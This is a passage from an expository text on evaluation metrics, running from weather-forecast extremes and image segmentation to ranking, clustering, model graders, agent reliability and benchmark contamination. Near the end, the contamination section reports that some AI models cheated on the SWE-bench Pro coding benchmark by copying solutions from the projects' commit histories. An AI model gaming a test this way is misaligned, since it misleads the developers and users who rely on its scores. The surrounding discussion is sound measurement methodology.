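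Weather forecasting provides a disputed example. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with HRES, the leading physics-based forecast. Most of the AI models had a lower RMSE for temperature over all land areas in 2020. But HRES did better at almost all lead times on the 162,751 cases when the temperature broke the local heat record for that month. In those cases, the AI forecasts were too low, and their errors grew with the margin by which the temperature exceeded the record. The paper concludes that the AI models have a structural problem with conditions beyond their training data.

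Two replies argue that much of this result comes from the metric. The AI models output a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, so they predict the mean of the possible temperatures. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq et al., 2026) points out that even a perfect forecast of the mean looks biased if the tester selects the days that turned out extreme. Suppose that, given everything known in advance, tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the record is 40°C. Among such days, those that break the record average 41.1°C, so the ideal forecast of 38°C is on average 3.1 degrees too low. On days above 42°C it is on average 4.7 degrees too low, so the error grows with the margin above the record even though the forecast is ideal.

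Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by repeating the comparison on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. But HRES is a single physical simulation of the weather, so it does not shrink towards the mean. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that HRES also had a much lower RMSE on records than the average of an ensemble from the same physics-based system. That gap cannot be due to AI, because both forecasts use the same physics.

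A fairer test compares predicted distributions on all days, including those when no record fell, so that false alarms count as well as misses. Using this test for record heat in 2022, Wessel and colleagues found that two AI ensembles had Brier scores 24% and 21% lower than the physics-based ensemble's at a lead time of three days. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. Van Velthoven and colleagues also found an advantage for AI on heat and cold records, though its advantage on wind records faded at longer lead times and when records were broken by larger margins.

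The ranking depends partly on which estimate of the actual weather is treated as the truth. Two standard datasets contain 622,799 and 795,818 record-breaking cases for 2022, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. The advantage of Wessel's two AI ensembles became inconsistent when they were scored against the first dataset. It reappeared, though smaller, against readings from 5,778 weather stations. On balance, the replies are convincing about what AI ensembles can predict. Zhang and colleagues' result still matters to anyone who uses a single AI forecast as a warning, because a forecast of the mean will usually be too low when a record is broken.

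Plotting a model's errors (forecast minus actual) against each input, such as outdoor temperature, can reveal problems that an average hides. If the errors drift below zero on cold days, the model underestimates demand on those days. If the errors spread out on cold days, a prediction interval of constant width will be too narrow for them. Plotting errors against the actual outcome is less reliable, because even an ideal forecast of the mean is too low for the highest outcomes.

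Breaking the error down by region serves the same purpose. The AI ensemble whose Brier score for record heat was 21% lower worldwide was only 1% to 2% better than the physics-based ensemble in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes. A forecaster there should give more weight to the local figure, but a few heatwaves in a single year can determine it.

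## Metrics for image localisation, ranking and clustering

A segmentation model marks the pixels of an image that belong to an object, such as a tumour on a scan. An object detector draws a box around each object and names its class. Both can recognise an object but misplace it, so testers compare the predicted region P with a reference region G, usually drawn by a human expert.

### Overlap and boundary distance

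The two standard measures of overlap are intersection over union (IoU) and the Dice coefficient:

IoU = |P ∩ G|/|P ∪ G| = TP/(TP + FP + FN),

Dice = 2|P ∩ G|/(|P| + |G|) = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where |P| is the number of pixels in P, or of voxels in a three-dimensional scan. Dice is the F1 score applied to pixels, and neither measure rewards a model for correctly leaving a large background blank. Because Dice = 2 IoU/(1 + IoU), the two always rank models in the same order on a single image. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, therefore advise against reporting both as if they were separate evidence.

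Both measures depend heavily on the size of the object. Suppose a model misses four pixels of an object and wrongly adds four others.

| Object | Pixels | Dice | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 square | 10,000 | 0.9996 | 0.999 |
| 20 × 20 square | 400 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 3 × 3 square | 9 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

In practice, larger objects have longer outlines and so more misplaced pixels, but smaller objects still score lower for the same shift. Moving the prediction sideways by one pixel gives a Dice of 0.99 for the largest square and 0.67 for the smallest. Two experts tracing the same small lesion could easily differ by that much.

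The averaging method determines how much each object affects the score. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) notes that a mean of Dice over separate regions rewards developers mostly for reducing errors on small ones. Calculating a single Dice over all the voxels of a scan rewards them mostly for reducing errors on large ones. For example, a patient might have one lesion of 1000 voxels and five of 10 voxels each. Model A marks 950 voxels of the large lesion and nothing else, for a Dice of 0.95. Model B marks 850 voxels of the large lesion and 8 of each small one, for a Dice of 0.92. Model A scores higher, although it misses five of the six lesions and model B finds them all.

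Overlap is also a poor measure of how well two outlines match. A model that misses a rim one pixel wide all round the 100 × 100 square misses 396 pixels, as does one that misses a notch 18 pixels wide and 22 deep in one side. Dice is 0.98 in both cases, but in radiotherapy the notch could leave part of a tumour untreated. The Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point on one boundary to the nearest point on the other, is 1.4 pixels for the rim and 22 for the notch.

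A single stray pixel far from the object, whether in the model's output or the expert's drawing, can make the Hausdorff distance very large. Many testers therefore use the 95th percentile of the distances (HD95), which ignores the largest 5%. Another option is the normalised surface distance, the share of the boundary that lies within a chosen tolerance. Boundary metrics are still uncommon. Of 61 studies of brain tumour scans in *A paradigm shift toward explainable and federated intelligence*, 17 reported Dice and four reported a Hausdorff distance or HD95.

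### Finding each object

When missing an object matters more than outlining it imprecisely, the tester should count objects instead of pixels. This requires a rule for when a prediction counts as a match, usually a minimum IoU. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis (MS) Lesion Segmentation Models*, Basit, Rashid and colleagues (2026) required an IoU above 0.35. They tested nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network, on 22 cases from a public collection of brain scans and grouped the results by lesion size.

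| Lesion size (voxels) | Recall | Precision | Mean Dice | HD95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 1.3 |
| 100 to 400 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.6 |
| Over 400 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 4.3 |

The model found 88% of the large lesions and 5% of the smallest. HD95 makes it look better on the smallest lesions, because HD95 can be computed only for lesions the model found, and when a match is only a few voxels wide, the predicted and true boundaries can't be far apart.

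Part of the drop in recall comes from the matching rule. With four misplaced pixels, the nine-pixel square has an IoU of 0.38 and counts as found, but a fifth lowers the IoU to 0.29 and makes it a miss. Recall figures from studies with different matching rules are not comparable. *Learning to Look Closer* (2025) accepts an overlap of a single voxel, whereas the competition described in *Adaptive Post-Processing Drives Instance-Level Detection in Stroke Lesion Segmentation* (2026) required an IoU of 0.25 and treated an overlap of 0.209 as a complete miss.

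The breakdown by size matters when a model moves to another clinic. Basit and colleagues associate small lesions with early disease. If 10% of lesions at the hospital that validated nnU-Net fall in the smallest group and 30% in each of the others, then with the recalls in the table the model detects 66% of all lesions. At a clinic for newly diagnosed patients, where the shares from smallest to largest might be 50%, 40%, 10% and zero, it would detect 32%, even though its recall at each size is unchanged. A high pooled Dice at the hospital would not have predicted this drop.

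Object detectors also give each box a score, so testers can vary the threshold. They can't draw an ROC curve, because nobody can count the places where a detector correctly drew no box. The usual metric is average precision. Suppose a street scene contains four pedestrians and a detector returns five boxes. In order of score, they are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 0.75, and the pedestrian whom the detector missed contributes zero, so

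average precision = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4 = 0.69.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision for each class. If average precision for cars is 0.91, mAP for the two classes is 0.80. mAP also depends on the minimum IoU required for a match. If the third correct box has an IoU of 0.6, it counts when the minimum is 0.5 but not when it is 0.75, and the stricter rule lowers average precision for pedestrians to 0.5. Many benchmarks average the results over several minimum IoU values.

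The term "mean average precision" does not always refer to the same metric. Reinke and colleagues trace a different version to a 2018 competition on finding cells, whose organisers replaced precision with TP/(TP + FP + FN). Later papers copied the name. For the five boxes above, the competition's formula gives 3/6 = 0.5.

As with classifiers, average precision falls when negative cases become more common. Suppose a camera films more empty streets and the detector draws two false boxes there. One scores higher than every other box, and the other scores between the first two correct boxes. Precision at each correct box is now 0.5, and average precision falls from 0.69 to 0.375, though the detector still finds the same three pedestrians.

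### Choosing a metric from the problem

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for choosing metrics, based on problems like these. A consortium of 73 experts agreed on it through repeated surveys and discussions. The companion paper by Reinke and colleagues lists 37 sources of pitfalls. It also reports that the organisers of 24% of 138 image-analysis competitions justified their metrics by common practice, which is a reason to have a procedure.

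The user first decides whether the task is to classify a whole image, detect objects, label pixels, or outline each object separately. They then describe the problem in a "fingerprint", a list of features such as the size of the objects and the reliability of the reference drawings. A decision tree leads from the fingerprint to a set of metrics.

| Feature of the problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|
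| One large object, such as a liver | Dice or IoU, with a boundary metric |
| Several objects, all of which the model must find | Detection metrics that count objects |
| Very small objects | Detection metrics with a lower minimum IoU |
| Objects of very different sizes | A lower minimum IoU and separate results by size |
| Missing part of an object is worse than marking too much, or the reverse | F_β, with β set to match |
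| Thin, branching objects, such as blood vessels | Dice along the centre line |
| Experts who disagree about the outline | Normalised surface distance |

The choice of metric depends on the task, not the algorithm. A developer who trained a network to maximise Dice has no reason to test it with Dice if the clinic needs a count of lesions. Maier-Hein and colleagues also recommend calculating segmentation metrics for each image before averaging, because pixels in one image are not independent.

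The evidence for the framework is mostly agreement among experts. At least 93% of the consortium supported each part of the decision tree, but as Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a list of correct metrics to check it against. Experts also revise their views. The framework includes F1 and MCC among its options for classifiers, but two members of the consortium, Van Calster and Collins, later co-wrote the paper that calls both inadvisable for medical decisions. The advice on segmentation has stronger support, because much of it follows from arithmetic like that above.

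*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) extends the framework with pitfalls for video, collected with 92 experts. A model whose predictions switch back and forth between the right and wrong stage of an operation can have higher per-frame accuracy than a steadier model. Averaging Dice over all frames can hide failures in the few minutes when a mistake would be most dangerous.

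*Metrics for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Gonzales, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes the metrics in ROADMAP, a taxonomy for radiology. ROADMAP defines 207 metrics in a form that software can read and links each to one or more of 18 aspects of performance, such as calibration or segmentation. Software could use it to check, for example, whether a report omits calibration. Unlike Metrics Reloaded and *MIDRC-MetricTree*, another decision tree for medical imaging, ROADMAP does not try to choose metrics for a given problem. But its standard definitions would help with confusions like the two meanings of mAP.

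### Ranked lists

Search engines and recommenders return an ordered list, and users rarely look far down it. Precision at k is the share of relevant items among the first k. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant item, and its mean over many searches is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) uses graded relevance and gives less credit lower down:

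DCG at k = Σ rel_i/log₂(i + 1), summed over positions i = 1 to k,

where rel_i is the relevance of the item at position i. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives the normalised version, nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose three documents are relevant to a query, with grades of 3, 2 and 1, and a search engine returns five documents with grades 0, 3, 2, 0 and 1, in that order. Precision at 5 is 3/5 and the reciprocal rank is 1/2. The DCG is 3/1.58 + 2/2 + 1/2.58 = 3.28. The best order, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, has a DCG of 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.76, so nDCG is 3.28/4.76 = 0.69.

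| Grades in order | Precision at 5 | Reciprocal rank | nDCG at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 2, 0, 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 3, 0, 2, 0, 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 1, 0, 0, 3, 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.64 |

Precision at 5 ignores the order of the first five documents, and with only three relevant documents it can't exceed 0.6. Reciprocal rank suits someone who needs one answer, such as the address of a shop, but it gives the last list a score of 1 even though the best document is fourth. nDCG is the best of the three when some documents are much more useful than others. Some testers replace rel_i with 2^rel_i − 1, which gives the top grade more weight and lowers the first list's nDCG to 0.67, so a report should state which formula it uses.

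Relevance grades from human judges are expensive, so companies often use clicks from their logs instead. But users can only click on what they notice. Suppose 1000 people see a list in which documents A and B would each be useful to 300 of them. Everyone looks at A, in first place, but only 20% look at B, in fifth. If people click on every useful document they notice, A gets 300 clicks and B gets 60. A tester who treats clicks as relevance will then favour systems that rank documents as the original system did, and penalise any new system that puts B above A, although the two documents are equally useful.

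One correction is to divide each document's clicks by the chance that users looked at it, which gives 300/1 = 300 for A and 60/0.2 = 300 for B. The company can estimate these chances by randomly swapping results for a small share of users. The corrected figures are noisy for positions that few users look at, since a click at a position with a 1% chance counts as 100 clicks. The correction doesn't work for items that the old system never showed.

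A ranker's headline score is thus least informative about new items. If a shop splits its log at random, the training and test data will contain mostly the same products, so a high nDCG mainly reflects how well the system ranks familiar products. Splitting the log by date, and scoring products launched after the training period separately, tests the ranker under conditions closer to those it will face next month. The shop still has to show some new products at random, or it will have no clicks on those its old system didn't show.

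### Clusters and anomalies

A clustering algorithm sorts cases into groups without labels. If the tester has true groups to compare with, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures agreement over pairs of cases:

ARI = (N − E)/(M − E),

where N is the number of pairs that share a group in both groupings, E is the number expected by chance, and M is the mean of the two groupings' numbers of same-group pairs. Suppose six patients have the true groups {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and an algorithm returns {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}. Of the 15 pairs, 6 share a true group, 7 share a cluster and 4 share both. Then E = 6 × 7/15 = 2.8, M = 6.5, and ARI = (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. Identical groupings have an ARI of 1, and random ones average 0.

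Without true groups, testers often use the silhouette, which measures how compact and well separated the clusters are. For one case it is

(b − a)/max(a, b),

where a is the mean distance to the other cases in its cluster and b is the mean distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The average over all cases runs from −1 to 1.

A high silhouette doesn't mean that the clusters are useful, because the silhouette doesn't measure whether distance reflects anything of interest. Suppose one scanner gives readings of 10 for a healthy patient and 11 for a sick one, while another gives 50 and 51. A two-cluster algorithm will group the readings by scanner. The silhouette is 0.975, but the ARI against the diagnoses is −0.5. Grouping the patients by diagnosis would give a silhouette of −0.49.

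The clusters may not exist. Values spread evenly between 0 and 1 form no groups, but cutting them in half still gives an average silhouette of about 0.63. To guard against this, a tester can run the same algorithm on artificial data without groups and compare the scores. An ARI computed against known groups is better evidence, but only for the grouping that the labels describe, and the same patients could also form sensible groups by age.

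The silhouette and the ARI can both miss a change in the number of groups. Suppose half of a company's customers have a value of 0 and half a value of 10. Two clusters then have a silhouette of 1. Later the second group splits, with half its members moving to 9 and half to 11. If the company keeps its two clusters, the silhouette falls only to 0.95, although there are now three groups. An ARI calculated from the old labels would not fall. To detect the split, the company would have to refit the model with different numbers of clusters or look at the cases within each one.

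Anomaly detectors give unusual cases high scores. If a bank has transactions labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, it can use sensitivity, PPV or average precision to test how well its detector finds fraud. But if staff investigate only the transactions that the detector flags, the bank learns its PPV and not its sensitivity, because nobody has looked for the frauds it missed. The bank could check a random sample of the unflagged transactions, but the sample would have to be large, which makes it expensive. If one unflagged transaction in 10,000 is fraudulent, a sample of 1000 will usually contain none.

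Without labels, the bank can check whether the detector ranks transactions similarly after retraining, but a detector can be consistently wrong. The bank can also insert artificial frauds, but this shows only how well the detector finds frauds of that kind. Sensitivity measured with complete labels is still an average over the kinds of fraud in the test data, and may not hold when criminals change their methods. If the bank has labels for several kinds of fraud, it can leave one kind out of training and tuning and measure how many frauds of that kind the detector catches.

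## Metrics for language models and agents

A tumour classification can be checked against a single correct label, malignant or benign, but a medical report has many acceptable summaries. Testers who grade free text therefore have to measure something that usually accompanies a good answer.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

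where p is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of one) that actually came next. It is the exponential of log loss. If a model gives the four tokens of a sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its perplexity is 2.8, as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Developers use it to compare versions of a model during training. It doesn't show whether the model's own answers are true, since a popular misconception can be very easy to predict.

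BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short phrases that an output shares with a reference text. BLEU mainly measures precision and ROUGE usually measures recall. If the reference is "The scan shows no sign of cancer", the output "The scan shows a sign of cancer" shares six of its seven words but means the opposite. "Nothing on the images suggests a malignancy" is correct but shares only "the".

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. This suits dates and arithmetic. But "twelve" is marked wrong if the reference is "12", so the score partly measures whether the model uses the expected format.

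Testers can evaluate code by running unit tests, which check whether the code gives the right results for chosen inputs. Any working solution should pass, but a badly written test can reject one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called get_annotation. The task description never mentions that name, so many valid solutions fail.

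Human raters can judge any text. They usually see two answers and pick the better one, and the metric is the share of comparisons a model wins. Raters who can't check a legal or medical claim may pick the answer that reads better.

### Grading by another model

Human raters are slow and expensive, so testers often use a language model to grade instead. On MT-Bench, an early set of chat questions, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), human annotators agreed with each other at a comparable rate.

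An agreement rate doesn't show whether a grader's disagreements with people are random. Suppose people prefer model A's answers to model B's in 60% of comparisons. A grader that disagrees with them at random 20% of the time will prefer A in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of comparisons, so A is still ahead, and more comparisons will confirm it. Another grader also disagrees with people in 20% of comparisons, but only in ones where people preferred A's answer and B's was longer. It will prefer A in 40% of comparisons, and more comparisons will make the wrong result look more certain.

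Model graders have biases of this second kind. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* lists rough sizes for three of them: 5% to 15% for the position of an answer, 10% to 20% for its length, and 10% to 25% for a preference for outputs from the grader's own model family. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested models that grade answers to questions involving images. Swapping the order of two answers changed some graders' preferences much more than others'. The graders were even more sensitive to length when a longer answer meant the same as a shorter one, and they tended to score their own answers higher. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling an answer as the grader's own or as another model's can bias the grade in both directions.

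A tester can correct for order bias by asking the grader twice, with the answers swapped, and counting a win only if it picks the same answer both times. Length bias is harder to correct because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias differs between model families, so a correction developed for one grader may not work for another. Adding more graders doesn't solve the problem either. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) points out that agreement between graders shows only that they are consistent, since they could all share a preference that users don't have.

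The best check on a model grader is to have people regrade a sample and look at each kind of verdict separately. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used two model graders to check 19,390 messages from simulated customers for statements without a basis in the material. Two people reviewed 120 of the messages. They confirmed most of the "grounded" verdicts but a much smaller share of the "ungrounded" ones. A single agreement rate would have hidden this gap, just as accuracy hides the difference between PPV and NPV.

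### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example to change a booking. It may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at the same task on the next. Two metrics describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a task with success chance p and independent attempts,

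pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k,

and the tester averages each over all tasks.

| | Agent A: 80% chance on every task | Agent B: always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80% | 80% |
| pass@3 | 99.2% | 80% |
| pass^3 | 51.2% | 80% |

A benchmark that runs each task once gives both agents 80%, but which one is better depends on the job. A programmer with good unit tests can let agent A try three times and keep whichever solution passes. A company that issues refunds can't easily reverse a wrong payment, so it would prefer agent B, as long as it can identify the requests B gets wrong and send them to staff. If it can't identify them in advance, B's consistency helps much less, because the same customers' requests will fail however often they try.

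Pass@k comes from code generation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, to measure the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. An attempt passes if the final database matches the only correct outcome and the agent has given the customer any required information. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. The database check is objective but incomplete, because an agent can break the policy and still pass, for example by making the right refund without asking the customer to confirm it.

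If an agent succeeds on c of n attempts at a task, the unbiased estimates are

pass^k ≈ C(c, k)/C(n, k) and pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Raising the observed success rate to the power k is simpler but too optimistic. With three attempts at a task that succeeds half the time, the true pass^3 is 0.125, and cubing the observed rate gives 0.25 on average.

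*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@k describes only the current model and does not predict or set a limit on its performance after more training. Developers sometimes still treat a high pass@k as a sign of what more training could achieve.

### How consistent agents are

Li and colleagues ran 507 business tasks, such as updating an insurance claim, 20 times each. An attempt counted as a success only if the final records were right and nothing else had changed.

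| Model | One attempt | All 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 are nine points apart on one attempt and 30 points apart on twenty attempts. If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of solving every task, its pass^20 would be 0.03%, so it is much closer to agent B than to agent A. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, which would look excellent if pass@20 were the only metric reported.

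Other benchmarks also show large differences between models. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 467 tasks five times each. When a task counted only if all five attempts succeeded, the strongest models scored 1.8 to 3.8 points lower than on a single attempt, while the small model gpt-5.4-mini scored 26.3 points lower. On the coding tasks of *SWE Atlas* (2026), pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores.

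Consistency is useful only when the agent succeeds. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each of 18 tasks in one group. Its pass@3 and pass^3 on those tasks were equal, like agent B's, but both were zero.

The broadest study is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web research and handling files, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times under the same conditions. Further runs reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed the format of the data that tools returned. The researchers measured outcome consistency as

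average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeeded. The measure is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 for one that succeeds exactly half the time. With unlimited attempts, agent A would score 0.36 and agent B would score 1. With only five attempts, luck raises A's average to 0.49, and even an agent that succeeds at random half the time averages 0.2.

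Outcome consistency was modest for every model. Overall reliability, which also includes robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence ratings, improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The newer models' confidence ratings matched their average success rate better, but on GAIA they separated correct answers from wrong ones no better than the older models' ratings did. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks and tested each with only one way of connecting the models to their tools, so the results are a narrow basis for a claim about the whole industry.

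They also found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, which seems to contradict *APIFlow-Bench*. The difference in metrics may partly explain this. A weak model that fails every time scores high on outcome consistency but zero on pass^k.

Whether agents need a separate metric for consistency depends on how accurate they become. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the issue would disappear at a high enough accuracy, which they put at 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work. That range seems about right because, if errors are independent, an agent with 99% accuracy has only a 37% chance of handling 100 requests without a mistake, compared with 90% for an agent with 99.9% accuracy.

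### Wording and the test harness

Rewording the instructions can change a model's score even when the task stays the same. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues divided each model's accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals. Most of the strongest models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. A customer's request in τ-bench leads to the same few database operations however it is phrased, whereas a slightly different reading of a research question in GAIA can start a different web search, and the error then grows. Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, though the tests covered only a few kinds of change.

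The order of the options may affect a model's score on multiple-choice questions. A tester can shuffle the options and count a question as correct only if the model picks the right answer in every order. A model that always chooses the first of four options would score about 25% under ordinary scoring and 0% under this rule.

The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can matter more than the model or the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, scored by how efficiently a player completes them compared with humans. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

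| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter, but changes it by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, where low effort scores lower than none.

OpenAI had complained about the harness before. In July 2026, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also support the claim that the harness affects scores.

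OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that its products use. ARC Prize reports results with both those settings and the Standard harness, which it treats as the fair way to compare providers. Both positions are reasonable, because a company that will use the provider's own software needs a different number from a researcher who wants to compare models under equal conditions. It is a mistake, however, to compare one model's score from one setup with another model's score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison of this kind, between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

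### Contaminated and faulty benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. A correct answer may then be memorized rather than a solution to a new problem. SWE-bench Verified is especially prone to contamination because its 500 tasks come from real bug fixes in public software projects.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about these tasks over up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or details of the problem statement word for word. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points that added to their scores.

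OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that weren't in the task description. These percentages don't apply to the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved reliably, but the flawed tasks still number 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that lacked it could score at most 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, so a higher score could well have meant that a model had memorized more of the tasks.

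OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation within five months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken, and human engineers classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete solutions pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, this was the engineers' most common label, compared with 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Since nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, the true share could be higher.

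Models had nevertheless reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, partly because lenient tests raise scores while overly strict ones lower them. Cheating may also have contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. If 24% are unsolvable, a model could score at most 76% without cheating.

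Faulty tasks distort other metrics as well. Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. On the remaining 26, the agents' calibration improved along with their accuracy, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. A broken test that rejects every solution also makes an agent appear to fail consistently, like agent B.

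### Error bars

The usual standard error of accuracy assumes independent cases. Benchmark cases are often not independent, because several questions may be about the same text or each task may be run several times.

If a test has m questions per text and results on the same text have correlation ρ, the variance of the score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the results were independent. Suppose a model gets 80% right on a test of 100 questions, five on each of 20 texts. The standard error would be 4 percentage points if the results were independent, but with ρ = 0.5 it is 4 × √3 = 6.9 points.

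For n independent tasks with k attempts each, the standard error is

sqrt((V + W/k)/n),

where V is the variance of the success chance between tasks and W is the average of p(1 − p) within tasks. More attempts reduce only the second part. On 100 tasks, agent A has V = 0 and W = 0.16, so going from one attempt to 20 cuts its standard error from 4 points to 0.9. Agent B has V = 0.16 and W = 0, so its standard error stays at 4 points, and only more tasks would reduce it.

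The tester can bootstrap whole tasks, keeping all the attempts at each one together, as Li and colleagues did. This gave a standard error of 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5, whereas treating its 10,140 attempts as independent would have given 0.5 points. GPT-5.4's score of 65.4%, with a standard error of 1.6 points, is therefore too close to Opus 5's 66.5% to show which model is better. Comparing many models on a leaderboard requires even more caution. In a simulation for *APIFlow-Bench*, chance alone produced a gap of about seven points between the best and worst of 19 equally good models on 467 tasks, and tasks that share a simulated environment would widen that gap.

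The right unit to resample depends on whether the claim is about new tasks or new business areas. Li and colleagues' error bars cover new tasks from the same five business areas, where Opus 5 scored between 50% (travel bookings) and 81% (retail). If a company in a sixth area treats those five as a random sample of business areas, the standard error of the average score is about 5 points. With only five areas, the 95% interval for that average extends about 14 points either way, and the interval for a single new area would be wider.

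## How accuracy, confusion matrices and ROC curves change when the data change

Error bars don't account for a change in the source of the cases, such as a move from a specialist hospital to a local clinic. Depending on the kind of change, some of a model's metrics keep their old values, and a tester can recalculate others without collecting new labels.

### A change in prevalence

Under label shift, malignant tumours become more or less common, but malignant and benign tumours each look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves that a model's error rates within each class then stay the same. The model receives only the inputs x, so the true class y can affect its output only through x. If P(x|y) stays fixed, the model flags the same share of malignant tumours as before, and the same share of benign ones.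 This is true at every threshold, so sensitivity, specificity, the ROC curve and AUROC do not change.

Accuracy and PPV also depend on prevalence, so they change when it does. Suppose a clinic uses ADNEX with the 10% threshold, and 5% of the tumours it sees are malignant. Of every 1000 women, 50 have cancer, and ADNEX flags 48 of them. It also flags 339 of the 950 women with benign tumours.

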